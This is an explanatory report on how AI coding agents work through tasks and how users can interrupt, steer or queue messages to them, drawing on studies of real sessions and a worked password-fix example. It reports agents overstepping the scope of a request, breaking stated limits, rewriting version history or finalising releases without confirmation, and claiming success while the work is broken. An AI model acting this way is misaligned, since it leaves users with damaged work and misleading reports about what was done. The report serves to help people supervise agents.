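# Steering an AI agent in the middle of a task: redirecting it, asking why, asking for a plan and narrowing its scope

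## How an agent works through a task, and where a user can step in

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, receiving the results and picking the next step until it hands control back to the user. People use agents to write software, operate a browser, search through documents and handle office work. The best-documented agents write code. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each take a request in ordinary language and may then work for many minutes, opening files, running commands and changing code, before they answer.

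On a long run, an agent's work can drift further and further from what the user asked for or meant. The user can step in before the run ends, but what they can do at any moment, and how much it helps, depends on how the agent's loop works.

Suppose a web shop's code is in a repository of 400 files, and a developer there gives a coding agent this request: "Password-reset links expire after 5 minutes; customers need an hour. Fix it." The agent only needs to change one constant in `auth/tokens.py`, from 300 seconds to 3600, and update the one test that checks it. After 30 tool calls, the agent is still working. It has read 21 files, run 5 commands and edited 4 files that didn't need changing.

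### The loop, step by step

The word "agent" covers several pieces of software. UT Austin's course slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, split every step among three layers. The model chooses the step, the harness checks it against the rules and passes it on, and the operating system or an outside service carries it out. The harness is the program around the model. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), it runs tools, manages the model's input, enforces safety rules and saves the session.

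According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request (a tool call) with a tool's name and some arguments, and other software carries it out. The model itself never opens a file or runs a command. A tool call can be a click in a browser as well as an edit to a file, so the loop below also describes agents that do no programming.

1. The harness assembles the text that the model will receive. In Codex, according to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, this includes definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do without asking, any standing instructions from the user and the name of the current folder. The user's request comes last.
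2. The model processes all of this and produces either a message for the user or one or more tool calls. For the password request, the first output might be a call to search the repository for a word.
3. The harness checks whether its settings allow the call. If they require the user's consent, it pauses and shows a permission request. Otherwise it runs the tool at once.
4. The harness appends the tool call and its result to the text.
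5. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, and the cycle repeats from step 2 until the model produces a message without a tool call.

In this report, a turn is everything from the user's message to that closing message, when the user gets control back. Bolin uses the word this way and notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude Code, instead counts each round trip between model and tools as a turn, so a setting such as `max_turns` caps the number of round trips.

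The text that the harness sends has a maximum length, called the context window, which is measured in tokens (short pieces of text). The model's own output also counts towards this limit. Microsoft's *Your first agent session*, a guide to agents in the code editor VS Code, divides the contents into a fixed part (built-in instructions and tool definitions) and a part that grows (messages and tool results). The fixed part makes up most of the contents early in a session, but messages and tool results make up most of it later.

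The model works only from what is in its context window, which can be less than the agent can access. The shop's agent has access to all 400 files, but by call 30 its tools have fetched only 21 of them, along with the output of 5 commands. The model also has no private memory of the session. Anthropic's programming interface keeps no record between calls, so the harness sends the full history every time.

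### Why an early mistake persists

Suppose the 30 calls went as shown in the table. A cache is a store of recently used values that a program keeps to avoid recomputing them.

| Calls | What the agent does | What the result adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the repository for "timeout" | A line in `config/cache.py` that sets a timeout of 300; nothing from `auth/tokens.py`, where the constant has the name `RESET_LINK_TTL` |
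| 2 | Reads `config/cache.py` | The shop's cache drops values after 300 seconds |
| 3 | Searches for code that uses the cache | A list of files |
| 4–14 | Reads eleven of those files | Code for product pages, baskets and stock counts |
| 15 | Changes 300 to 3600 in `config/cache.py` | The edit succeeded |
| 16 | Runs the tests | One failure: a cache test expects 300 |
| 17–18 | Reads `tests/test_cache.py`, then edits it to expect 3600 | The edit succeeded |
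| 19–24 | Reads six more files on stock | Stock counts could now be an hour out of date |
| 25 | Edits `shop/stock.py` to give stock counts a shorter timeout | The edit succeeded |
| 26 | Runs the tests | All pass |
| 27–28 | Reads two files for outgoing mail | The wording of the password-reset email |
| 29 | Edits `emails/reset.html` to promise a link that lasts an hour | The edit succeeded |
| 30 | Runs the tests | All pass |

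Almost none of these steps looks foolish on its own. Five minutes is 300 seconds, the search found a timeout of 300 seconds, and the later steps assume that this was the right one. That guess, made at call 2, was wrong, and the agent is still acting on it 28 calls later.

A little notation shows why. Let $c_t$ be the text in the context window before step $t$, $a_t$ the model's output at that step and $o_t$ the result that the tool returns. The harness builds the next context by adding to the end of the old one:

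$$c_{t+1} = c_t \;\Vert\; a_t \;\Vert\; o_t$$

where $\Vert$ means "followed by". The model then draws its next output from a probability distribution that depends on the whole of that text:

$$a_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid c_{t+1})$$

So the output that first treated the cache as the cause is part of the input to every later step. In Bolin's description of Codex, each new input deliberately begins with an exact copy of the previous one, because the provider can reuse earlier computation only while the beginning stays identical. Codex does this where possible even when the user changes the agent's permissions mid-task. The harness adds a message about the new permissions and leaves the old one in place. A user's correction is normally added the same way, so the wrong assumption stays in the context alongside it.

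The assumption also affects the results, because each $o_t$ depends on the $a_t$ that produced it. Once the agent had settled on the cache, it searched for code that uses it and got back eleven files about caching. By call 14, the context contains a lot of material that fits the guess but no lines from `auth/tokens.py`. The edits then create more work. The failing test at call 16 and the stale stock counts are real problems, but they exist only because of the edit at call 15.

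Recovery is still possible. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent that corrects its course as results come in, and a result that contradicts the assumption enters the context like any other. If the agent had opened `auth/tokens.py`, it would probably have dropped the cache theory. But a tool call has to return the contradicting evidence, and the assumption leads the agent to make other calls. Anthropic advises users to give Claude Code a check that it can run, such as a test suite, because otherwise the only signal is that the work looks finished. The shop has such a check, but it is misleading here, because the test for reset links still expects 300 seconds and passes as long as `auth/tokens.py` holds 300.

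The harness does rewrite old text in one situation. When the context window is nearly full, it replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction. This gives the agent only a partial fresh start. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, but the summary is meant to keep the most recent exchanges and key decisions. In the shop's case, the summary would probably keep "raise the cache timeout" because it looks like a key decision.

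### Where the user can act

A user who steps in before the first edit loses the least work. According to the UT Austin slides, nothing changes on disk until the harness runs a tool that changes it, and in the example the first fourteen calls only search and read. A developer who steps in at call 3 has lost a minute or so and has nothing to clean up. The agent doesn't pause before editing on its own. To guarantee a pause, the user can switch on plan mode, which lets the agent investigate and propose changes but not edit until the user approves.

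A permission request gives the user a second chance to step in. In VS Code, the dialog shows the exact command the agent is about to run, and the user can approve it or select Skip and send a message that corrects the direction, according to Microsoft's guide. When the user refuses a call in Claude Code, the harness returns a rejection message in place of the tool's result. The model then typically tries another approach or reports that it can't go on, according to Anthropic. The model can't tell from a refusal alone whether the user objects to this one edit or to the whole idea behind it, so the user's explanation matters.

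Whether an approval request appears depends on the product and its settings. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code asks before most edits, shell commands and uses of the network. In that mode, at call 15 a developer who had asked about password links would see a request to change the cache settings, a fairly strong hint that the agent had gone off track. In its usual setup for a version-controlled project, described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex reads files, makes edits and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but requests approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. All four wrong edits are inside the folder, so the developer would see no request for them.

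Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible, aimed outside the user's environment or beyond the scope of the request. A mistaken but harmless-looking edit to a settings file would probably get through. Users who rely on permission requests to notice when the agent strays from the task may therefore want to check which mode they are in.

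A user's message can enter the loop between two tool calls. The model takes in new text only when the harness calls it again, so a message that arrives while a tool is running has to wait for that tool to finish. According to GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, if Copilot has already committed to a tool call, the message takes effect after the call completes, still within the same turn. Claude Code may run several reads at once, in which case it passes on the message when they have all finished. Some harnesses also let the user hold a message back until the turn is over.

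The user can also halt the turn. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for the next instruction. If the developer presses Esc during call 30, the test run stops, but the four edited files stay as they are on disk, and the context still contains everything that led to those edits.

The user can also step in after the turn, once the agent has delivered its closing message. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary turn ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The closing message therefore reflects the model's own judgment of its work. In the shop, it might well read "Password-reset links now last one hour", with all tests passing, while every link still expires after five minutes. At this point the user can compare the changed files with the request, keep or reject individual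 edits, return to a saved state or write the next message. The UT Austin slides separate this decision from any approval of a plan. Before the edits, the user judges whether the change is the right one to make, and afterwards whether it achieved its purpose.

### What the user can do there

At call 30, while the agent is still running, the developer first has to notice the drift. The list of edited files gives her reason to suspect it, since a request about password links has led to changes in stock counts. She can stop the agent, or leave it running and send it a message. She can ask why it changed the cache settings, or redirect it by telling it what to do instead. If she isn't sure where the right change belongs either, she can require a plan before the agent edits anything else. She can limit what it may change, for instance to the `auth` folder and its tests, and limit what it reads,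 so that the context doesn't fill up with another eleven files about caching. She can also undo the four edits and carry on from an earlier point, or abandon the conversation and start again with a request that names the file.

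## Recognising that an agent has drifted

A developer who checks on a drifting agent at call 30 finds nearly every line of the log plausible. To spot the drift, she has to know how agents tend to go wrong and what signs this leaves in the log. The best evidence comes from sessions that developers chose to publish, because they contain both what the agent did and what the developer said about it.

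### How agents go wrong in real sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The developers had used Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and a few other agents. The researchers looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that led the developer to correct the agent or complain. This definition is a little wider than drift because it includes cases where the agent pursued the right goal but wrote code that didn't work.

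A language model, GPT-5.4, read each whole session, because a complaint in message 8 may make sense only alongside an instruction in message 3. It described each episode and quoted the log in support, which produced 29,896 candidates. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported the descriptions and rejected almost half of the candidates. In roughly 40% of the rejected cases, the first pass had flagged something the developer never complained about. In another 36%, it had marked a task as skipped, although the agent might have done the work outside the saved chat. That left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a random sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine. They also rated 30 whole sessions for missed episodes, with an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

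Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven forms. An episode can take more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The signs in the last column are inferences from the forms, and the researchers didn't test how reliably such signs reveal drift.

| Form | Share of episodes | What happened in the logs | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 38.33% | A developer wanted one database column to accept empty values; the agent wrote a full migration workflow | An action that a stated limit rules out, or a plan that no longer mentions the limit |
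| Misread intent | 26.95% | A developer asked for pagination; the agent built infinite scrolling | The agent restates the task in terms the user wouldn't use |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.58% | The agent declared 10 of 10 tasks complete; the feature then failed on a missing database column | A claim of success with no relevant test after the last edit |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | The agent added a test that expected the wrong year | New failures after an edit, or repeated edits to the same lines |
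| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | The agent blamed outdated hosting settings for errors in the project's own files | An edit before the agent has looked at the code that causes the problem |
| Overreach | 10.20% | Agents added infrastructure that nobody had requested to a narrow task | Files or commands with no link to the request |
| Malformed command | 2.87% | The agent joined commands with a symbol that the user's shell doesn't accept | Error messages from the shell, or retries of the same command |

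The causes are less certain. The model matched the experts' agreed labels for cause in 72% of a sample, and the two experts had agreed with each other in only 65%. In the largest category, 36.49% of episodes, the agent failed to follow a clear instruction and nothing in the log explains why. In another 26.85%, the model couldn't determine a cause. So for well over half of the episodes, the log shows what went wrong but little about why.

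The other causes are more useful to someone watching an agent. An ambiguous or incomplete request caused 15.36% of episodes, and 44.10% of those in which the agent misread the developer's intent. Acting before gathering enough information caused 11.11% of episodes, and 41.01% of the wrong diagnoses. In 9.47% of episodes, the agent went beyond a scope it had understood. Loss of earlier context caused only 4.30%, so a broken constraint is weak evidence that the agent has forgotten it. In the remaining 2.44%, the agent followed its usual habits instead of a stated preference.

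In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost time and perhaps some trust, but the project was not damaged. In 8.44%, the developer could easily reverse the damage. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent crossed a clear limit on its authority, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation, or by rewriting the project's version history and deleting uncommitted work. Severity was the model's least accurate label, matching the experts in 64% of the sample. However, when the researchers ran 500 sessions through a different model, hard-to-reverse damage again stayed below 2%.

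The logs show how an episode was resolved in only 9.33% of cases. In those cases, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back 91.49% of the time, the developer took over 5.52% of the time, and the agent corrected itself unaided 2.99% of the time. These figures don't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes, because an episode enters the sample only if the developer objected. An agent that made an error at call 12 and repaired it at call 13 would normally not be counted. Nor is 91.49% the success rate of pushback, because it leaves out every episode whose ending is unknown. For malformed commands, the unaided share was much higher, at 20.21%. The shell reports such errors immediately, giving the agent evidence of its mistake that it would otherwise have to look for.

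Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer per user message. Wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code came to make up a smaller share of them, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a larger share. The share of broken constraints rose both for agents in code editors and for agents in the terminal. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both settings, but the rise isn't statistically significant in either alone. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obedience to a developer's limits, because tests can't easily measure obedience. If so, the drift that remains is the kind that a test suite is least likely to reveal. None of the sessions involves a model released after April 2026.

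The method misses drift that nobody complained about. If the shop's developer believed the message that reset links now last an hour and closed the session, the method would find no episode in it. It also misses cases where developers repaired the code by hand without mentioning it. Tang and colleagues expect the method to miss small bugs more often than broken constraints or overreach, which people tend to mention.

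### Reading the log of the password task

In the shop's log, the first visible sign of drift is the choice of files. The request was about password links, but calls 4 to 14 open code for product pages, baskets and stock counts. Reading widely isn't drift in itself. Agents typically read and search before they edit anything in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. The test is whether the developer can say how a file might be relevant to the request. She perhaps could for `config/cache.py`, since it contains a timeout, but she'd struggle by the third product page.

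Drift is easiest to see when the request names a file. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) describes a task that named `self-hosted-ci.yaml` as the file to change, but Copilot edited `scripts/ci.py`. The developer had it revert everything and then pointed it to the right file, which it changed correctly. In another case, Copilot edited 14 files, and the developer closed the proposal without comment and later solved the problem by editing 2. The type of action can also reveal drift. One user in SWE-chat asked for an update to a README file, saw the agent start running installation commands, interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

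At call 15 the agent edits before it has diagnosed the problem. It has found a 300-second timeout, but it hasn't seen any code that creates or checks a reset link. A developer can tell from the list of files alone that the agent hasn't looked at the thing she complained about.

The next calls are harder to judge. At call 18 the agent changes a test to match new behaviour, which is normal, and the correct fix also requires one changed test. But this test is an odd one to change because it concerns the cache. At call 25 the agent is repairing stock counts that its earlier edit put out of date. When an agent starts fixing side effects of its own changes, it's worth checking whether the original change was needed.

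The agent then reads and edits the password-reset email in calls 27 to 29, the first thing it has done that matches the words of the request. A developer who checked only these calls might well conclude that all was fine. The full list of changed files is a safer guide to whether the agent has drifted than its latest call.

The closing claim is also harder to check than the table suggests. The obvious warning sign is a claim of success with no test run, but this agent ran the whole suite at call 30. The outdated test for reset links would have failed if the links really lasted an hour, so a clean pass is evidence that the fix did *not* work. The developer would notice this only by asking which test would have changed its result if the claim were true. Requesting a reset link and trying it after ten minutes would also show whether the fix worked. These checks are worth doing because false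 claims of completion are common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 41% said that they often saw agents claim to be finished while parts were missing or broken.

The shop's request contained no explicit constraint. If the developer had added "don't touch the stock code", call 25 would have visibly broken that constraint. A plan or to-do list that had stopped mentioning it might have given an earlier hint, but only a weak one, since an agent can respect a constraint without repeating it. The agent's closing message is a poor place to check. In 27.56% of the inaccurate self-reports that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had broken a constraint and reported it as met.

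A long run is weak evidence of drift by itself. Sohail and colleagues counted iterations, meaning rounds of reasoning and tool use, in Copilot's first attempt at each task. The median was 34 when developers later merged the work into their project and 39 when they didn't. The two groups overlap so much that a developer can't use the count to tell success from failure.

### How often people step in

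The measured rate of intervention depends heavily on what a study counts. In the September 2026 release of SWE-chat, users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they pushed back after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Counting both, users intervened in about half of all turns. Papers that rely on the April release, including the one by Tang and colleagues, give 5% for interruptions and 41% for pushback. The September release covers 707 repositories and the April release covers 205, so the higher pushback rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents got worse.

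It also doesn't mean that half of all turns go wrong. Tang and colleagues, whose data include the April release, found only 0.051 episodes per user message in terminal sessions. They counted each episode once, no matter how many messages it took, and only if it had hindered the work. Baumann and colleagues counted every message that corrected the agent, including those that only supplied information it lacked. The Baumann data come from early adopters, about 16% of the sessions are from the logging tool maker's own repository, and sessions that users abandoned entirely may be missing from the logs.

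People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code usage from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that newcomers approve each action and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

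This is plausible, but the company lists other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more help. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so newcomers began with that style. Automatic review is now the default on most individual and team plans, so today's beginners may behave differently.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with drift. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), because they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%), or because the requirements had changed (5%).

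Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often step in when the agent has finished its plan and is about to act on it. In SWE-chat, the tool call Claude Code uses to leave plan mode makes up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

Studies disagree about how often agents stop to ask questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found such questions in only about 3% of Claude Code turns, fewer than the interruptions. They called the difference surprising but didn't explain it. Until somebody does, it seems unwise to assume that an agent has understood because it hasn't asked anything.

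Developers are more hands-off with Copilot's cloud agent. They assign it a task, and it returns a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's owners can accept or refuse. Sohail and colleagues studied 7,581 of these pull requests. In 58% of them, the developer never asked the agent for further work. In the rest, the median was two rounds of requests. Developers make these requests in comments, which start a new run after the previous one has ended, so they don't interrupt the agent mid-turn. Developers merged 78% of the pull requests on which they had requested further work, compared with 62% of the others. The comments may have improved the work, but developers may also have commented only on proposals they already thought were worth pursuing.

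Here too, the lack of a request for further work doesn't necessarily mean that the developer approved of what the agent did. Among the merged pull requests with no such request, 38% contained commits that the developer had added by hand. Developers who did ask for more work weren't always complaining. In 20 pull requests that the researchers read closely, 16 of the 36 interventions suggested a different design or added a requirement that the original task had lacked, while 12 reported a bug, an unfinished task or a misunderstanding.

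### Approving each step or watching the run

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, and 63% require approval or warnings before risky actions. Many evidently do both. The two methods catch different problems and have different drawbacks.

Approval has the great advantage of coming before the action, but it requires the user's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that manual approval, the earlier default, kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Users also scrutinise the requests less than they seem to. Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier caught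 89%. Anthropic has an interest in that result, and the testers might have taken more care with projects of their own.

The survey supports this, though. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful, since 70% of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved something without close review, against 43% of those who knew of none. But developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of changes, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Wu and colleagues think a diff may help because it gives people something concrete to check. The data are self-reported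 and correlational, so they can't show that inspecting diffs makes anyone more careful.

Approval is also weak at catching drift because each request shows one step without the steps that led to it. With manual approval, the shop's developer would probably see seven requests, four for edits and three for test runs. The first would come at call 15, after the agent had spent thirteen calls following the wrong lead. The file name should make her suspicious, but the request would also show a timeout going from 300 to 3600, the numbers she had in mind, and she could easily approve it if she were tired.

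Someone who watches the run sees the order of events and can object at call 5, before there is anything to approve. Watching suits the reasons people give for stepping in. In the survey, 65% intervene because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they requested. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. But unapproved edits take effect immediately, so a watcher who reacts late has edits to undo.

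Of the developers surveyed, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents, even though 83% said agents had reduced their workload overall. Those who found it more demanding to monitor an agent while doing other work were somewhat more likely to admit approving code they didn't fully understand (correlation 0.236).

The attention needed to notice drift depends on how long the turn lasts. The median turn in Claude Code was short enough for anyone to watch, at around 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and about 20 seconds in SWE-chat. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in the first and 55 minutes in the second. Long runs are also becoming easier to leave unattended. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so users get fewer permission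 requests that might prompt them to check the log.

None of these studies compares the two methods on drift, but the figures on damage suggest using them for different kinds of action, at least for code under version control. Most drift wastes time and does little other harm, so a user can let ordinary edits through and watch the direction of the work. The rare episodes with lasting damage mostly involved actions such as releases and deletions, where a request for approval is worth the interruption. Each request might also get more attention if there were fewer of them, though Wu and colleagues offer that only as a hypothesis.

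For the password task, this would mean checking the log after the first few calls, when the agent is choosing where to search, and checking the list of changed files before believing the agent's closing message.

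## Stopping, steering or queueing: how a message reaches a working agent

At call 30 the developer can send the agent a message in three ways. An interrupt halts the turn and hands control back to her. A steering message enters the running turn at the next gap between tool calls, and the agent continues from there. A queued message waits until the turn ends and then starts a new one. She may type the same words into the same box each time, and a key or setting determines how the harness delivers them.

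### How a steering message gets in

OpenClaw is an agent that people can message through chat apps such as Discord and Telegram. Its *Steering queue* describes step by step how a message enters a running turn. Suppose the model has issued three tool calls (a search, an edit and a test run), and the user's message arrives during the search.

1. The search runs to its end.
2. Before starting the edit, the harness checks for messages. It finds one and skips the two remaining calls.
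3. It writes a stand-in result for each skipped call, "Skipped to process an incoming message", which tells the model that the tool didn't run.
4. It adds the user's message after all three results.
5. It calls the model, which picks the next step with the message in its context.

The harness can skip calls only when they run one after another. When OpenClaw launches calls in parallel, they all finish before it checks for messages. It also launches the first call of a new batch without checking, so a message that arrives just after the model issues an edit call doesn't prevent that edit. In July 2026, OpenClaw still ran the whole batch before it passed on a message. The number of further actions the agent takes after the user presses Enter therefore depends on the product and its version.

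The model's interface requires the stand-in results. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* states that results must follow the calls they answer with no message in between. An identifier links each result to its call, and a request that puts text ahead of a result fails with an error, according to Anthropic. So a harness can't insert "not that file" between a call and its result, or leave a skipped call without a result. The model also needs that result because otherwise it would have no record of whether the edit had happened.

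In the notation used earlier for the context window, a steering message $u$ that arrives during step $t$ goes at the end of the next context:

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \;\Vert\; a_t \;\Vert\; o_t \;\Vert\; u$$

A steering message $u$ that enters after step $t$ can influence step $t+1$ and everything after it. A queued message enters only after the turn's last output, so the agent chooses every step of that turn without it. In both cases, whether the model acts on the message depends partly on its wording.

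A slow command can delay a steering message for a long time. OpenClaw holds the message even if a tool runs for more than two minutes, but its web interface has a "Send now" link that stops the tool, if it can stop safely, and continues the same turn with the message. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes a different shortcut for Claude Code. If the user presses Ctrl+Enter during a shell command, the command continues in the background and Claude reads the message at once. A subagent, a second agent that the first has started for part of the work, also continues in the background.

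If the turn ends before a gap comes, GitHub's development kit for Copilot moves the steering message to the front of the queue, so that the message starts the next turn.

### What current products do

The coding agents from Kiro and Replit steer by default, according to Kiro's *Queue steering* and Replit's guide to its agent. OpenClaw does too. In Codex's terminal version, Enter adds the message to the current turn and Tab queues it for the next, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*.

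| Product | Default for a message sent during a turn | Stop control | Pending messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot development kit | Queue | The program can abort the turn | Run in order, one turn each |
| Kiro | Steer; Ctrl+S switches to queue | Esc or Ctrl+C | On a stop, Kiro sends the pending steering message as a new request |
| Replit | Steer; a setting changes this to queue | Stop button | The user can edit, reorder or delete queued messages, or steer one into the current turn |
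| OpenClaw | Steer | `/stop` | A client program can withdraw a message until delivery starts |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | "Queue", but delivered after the running tool calls | Esc | On a stop, Claude Code sends them right away; the Up key takes them back |
| OpenAI's Codex, in the terminal | Steer; Tab queues | Esc | Queued text waits for the next turn |

The word "queue" is misleading in Claude Code, because a message "queued" while tools are running reaches the model within the same turn and so works as a steering message. Only commands, such as those that start with a slash, generally wait for the turn to end. If someone types "update the changelog" while Claude Code is working, the agent may start on it straight away unless they add "after you've finished the fix".

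The stop key can also do more than stop the agent. In Claude Code and Kiro, if a user types a hasty correction and then presses Esc to get time to think, Esc sends the correction and the agent starts working again. In Claude Code, pressing Up before Esc takes the message back. According to Anthropic, pressing Esc a second time opens a menu for returning to an earlier point in the session.

The effect of "send now" varies just as much. xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts* describes a coding agent in which it can cancel the turn. In Cursor, queued messages wait for the end of the turn, while Cmd+Enter sends a message at once for the agent to consider alongside its current work, according to a reply in the May 2026 forum thread *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*.

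These behaviours change within months. In April 2026, GitHub's page on Copilot in the terminal described both steering the agent and queueing instructions for later. By June, GitHub had changed the page to say there was no separate queue and anything typed during a task counted as steering. Codex's terminal version also used to queue messages when the user pressed Enter, according to a change note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a program derived from Codex.

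In a shared chat, people other than the one who started a task may be able to steer it. OpenClaw allows this by default, and the task keeps the permissions of the person who started it, so a colleague's message can lead to actions the colleague has no permission to take. Operators can switch off steering by other people, and the colleague's message then waits for its own turn.

### Does steering in Codex really steer?

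In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that steering in the Codex app behaved like a queue. The user started a task and sent "go" five times while Codex was thinking or responding. Codex finished the turn and then processed the messages one by one.

OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide to the interface behind Codex's VS Code extension, lists a command called `turn/steer` that adds the user's message to the running turn without creating a new one. A code change added the command in February 2026. In the note to that change, *feat(app-server): turn/steer API*, Lin explained that the app had been steering by requesting a new turn while the old one was still running. It got back a new turn's identifier, but the events it received still belonged to the old turn. The app could also treat a turn as active after the server had completed it.

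The user may have run into that older method, but there is a simpler explanation. They describe the model thinking and responding but don't mention any tool calls. If the model is only writing an answer, there may be no point before the end of the turn when it can take in a new message, so a steering message will look the same as a queued one. Readers can check their own version by giving Codex a task that needs several commands, asking it partway through to name the next file it opens, and seeing whether it does so before its closing message.

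OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* adds to the confusion by using "steering" in a sense that also covers lining up the next action to follow a tool call, which sounds rather like queueing.

### When to use which

A user should interrupt if the next action could do harm, because a steering message can't stop a call that is already running. GitHub's guide recommends steering when the agent is about to make a mistake, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already started a call that deletes a customer table or sends an email. Typing "stop" may be too slow for the same reason. OpenClaw's documentation warns that the message doesn't confirm that the work has stopped, and that the stop command takes a separate route.

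Interrupting a database migration or software installation halfway can leave a bigger mess than letting it finish. Unless the command itself is the problem, it's often better to let it complete and stop the agent before the next command.

An interrupt also makes sense when all the agent's work since some step is wasted. A steering message would make the agent continue immediately from its wrong edits, before the user had decided what to do with them. GitHub similarly advises users to consider aborting the turn and starting fresh when they want to change direction significantly. It also warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse, though it offers no measurements.

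Steering suits cases where the agent is going in the right direction but has a detail wrong. The current command and the files in the context are probably still useful, so there's little reason to stop the agent. The user only has to correct the detail before the agent builds on it.

Additional work belongs in the queue. A request for new tests may pull the agent away from a half-finished fix if it is sent as a steering message. In its advice on Codex Remote, OpenAI calls queueing "the safe default", and GitHub also recommends it for most messages. That seems right for extra tasks, but queueing is a poor default for corrections, because an agent that has misread the request will keep making edits that the user has to clean up.

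In the shop, the agent is running the tests at call 30. The tests do no harm, but all its work since call 2 is based on the wrong guess about the cache, so the developer should interrupt. A steering message would probably still arrive in time, after the test results and before the closing message. But the agent would then go straight on to `auth/tokens.py` with four unwanted edits still in place, and the developer would have to write her correction while the tests ran. If she stops the agent first, she can read the changes at her own pace and decide which to keep.

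If the agent had found the right file but typed 36000 instead of 3600, a steering message pointing out that an hour is 3,600 seconds would be enough. If she only wanted to add that links confirming a new email address should also last an hour, she could queue that request and let the agent finish the first job.

### What a halt leaves behind

The developer can restore the four edited files after stopping the agent, but can't always undo what it did outside the project. If it has emailed a customer or posted a comment, stopping it only prevents further messages.

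Some work may continue after the turn has ended. Coding agents often start programs in the background, such as a local copy of a website for testing. Claude Code also normally moves a command to the background when it reaches its time limit, so a script that the user assumed had timed out may still be changing files. The user can stop these tasks from the `/tasks` menu.

Similarly, an interrupt in Codex ends the turn but leaves background terminals running, and `/stop` ends those terminals, according to another change note in *Agent IDE*. In OpenClaw, `/stop` aborts the turn itself. If OpenClaw's agent is waiting for a background command, interrupting the wait leaves the command running.

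When a user presses Ctrl+Enter in Claude Code, any subagent that moves to the background keeps running, presumably on the instructions it had before the correction. Suppose the shop's agent had told a subagent to adjust more stock pages. The main agent could accept that the cache was the wrong target while the subagent kept editing code to suit the cache. After halting or redirecting the agent, the developer should therefore check the list of background tasks before the changed files, since a task that is still running can change the files again.

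### Stopping the model on the server

A halt also has to reach the servers that run the model. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, studies what happens on those servers when a harness cancels one request and sends a corrected one. The study used vLLM, an open-source program for running language models.

After a program cancels a request, it can still receive text that was already on its way. In 18 trials, the program received a total of 170 tokens this way. If the leftover text completed a tool call, a harness that failed to discard it could carry out an action the user had just tried to stop. The processors may also keep working on the old request for a while, which delays its replacement. In one test with a long input, the delay was 3.21 seconds.

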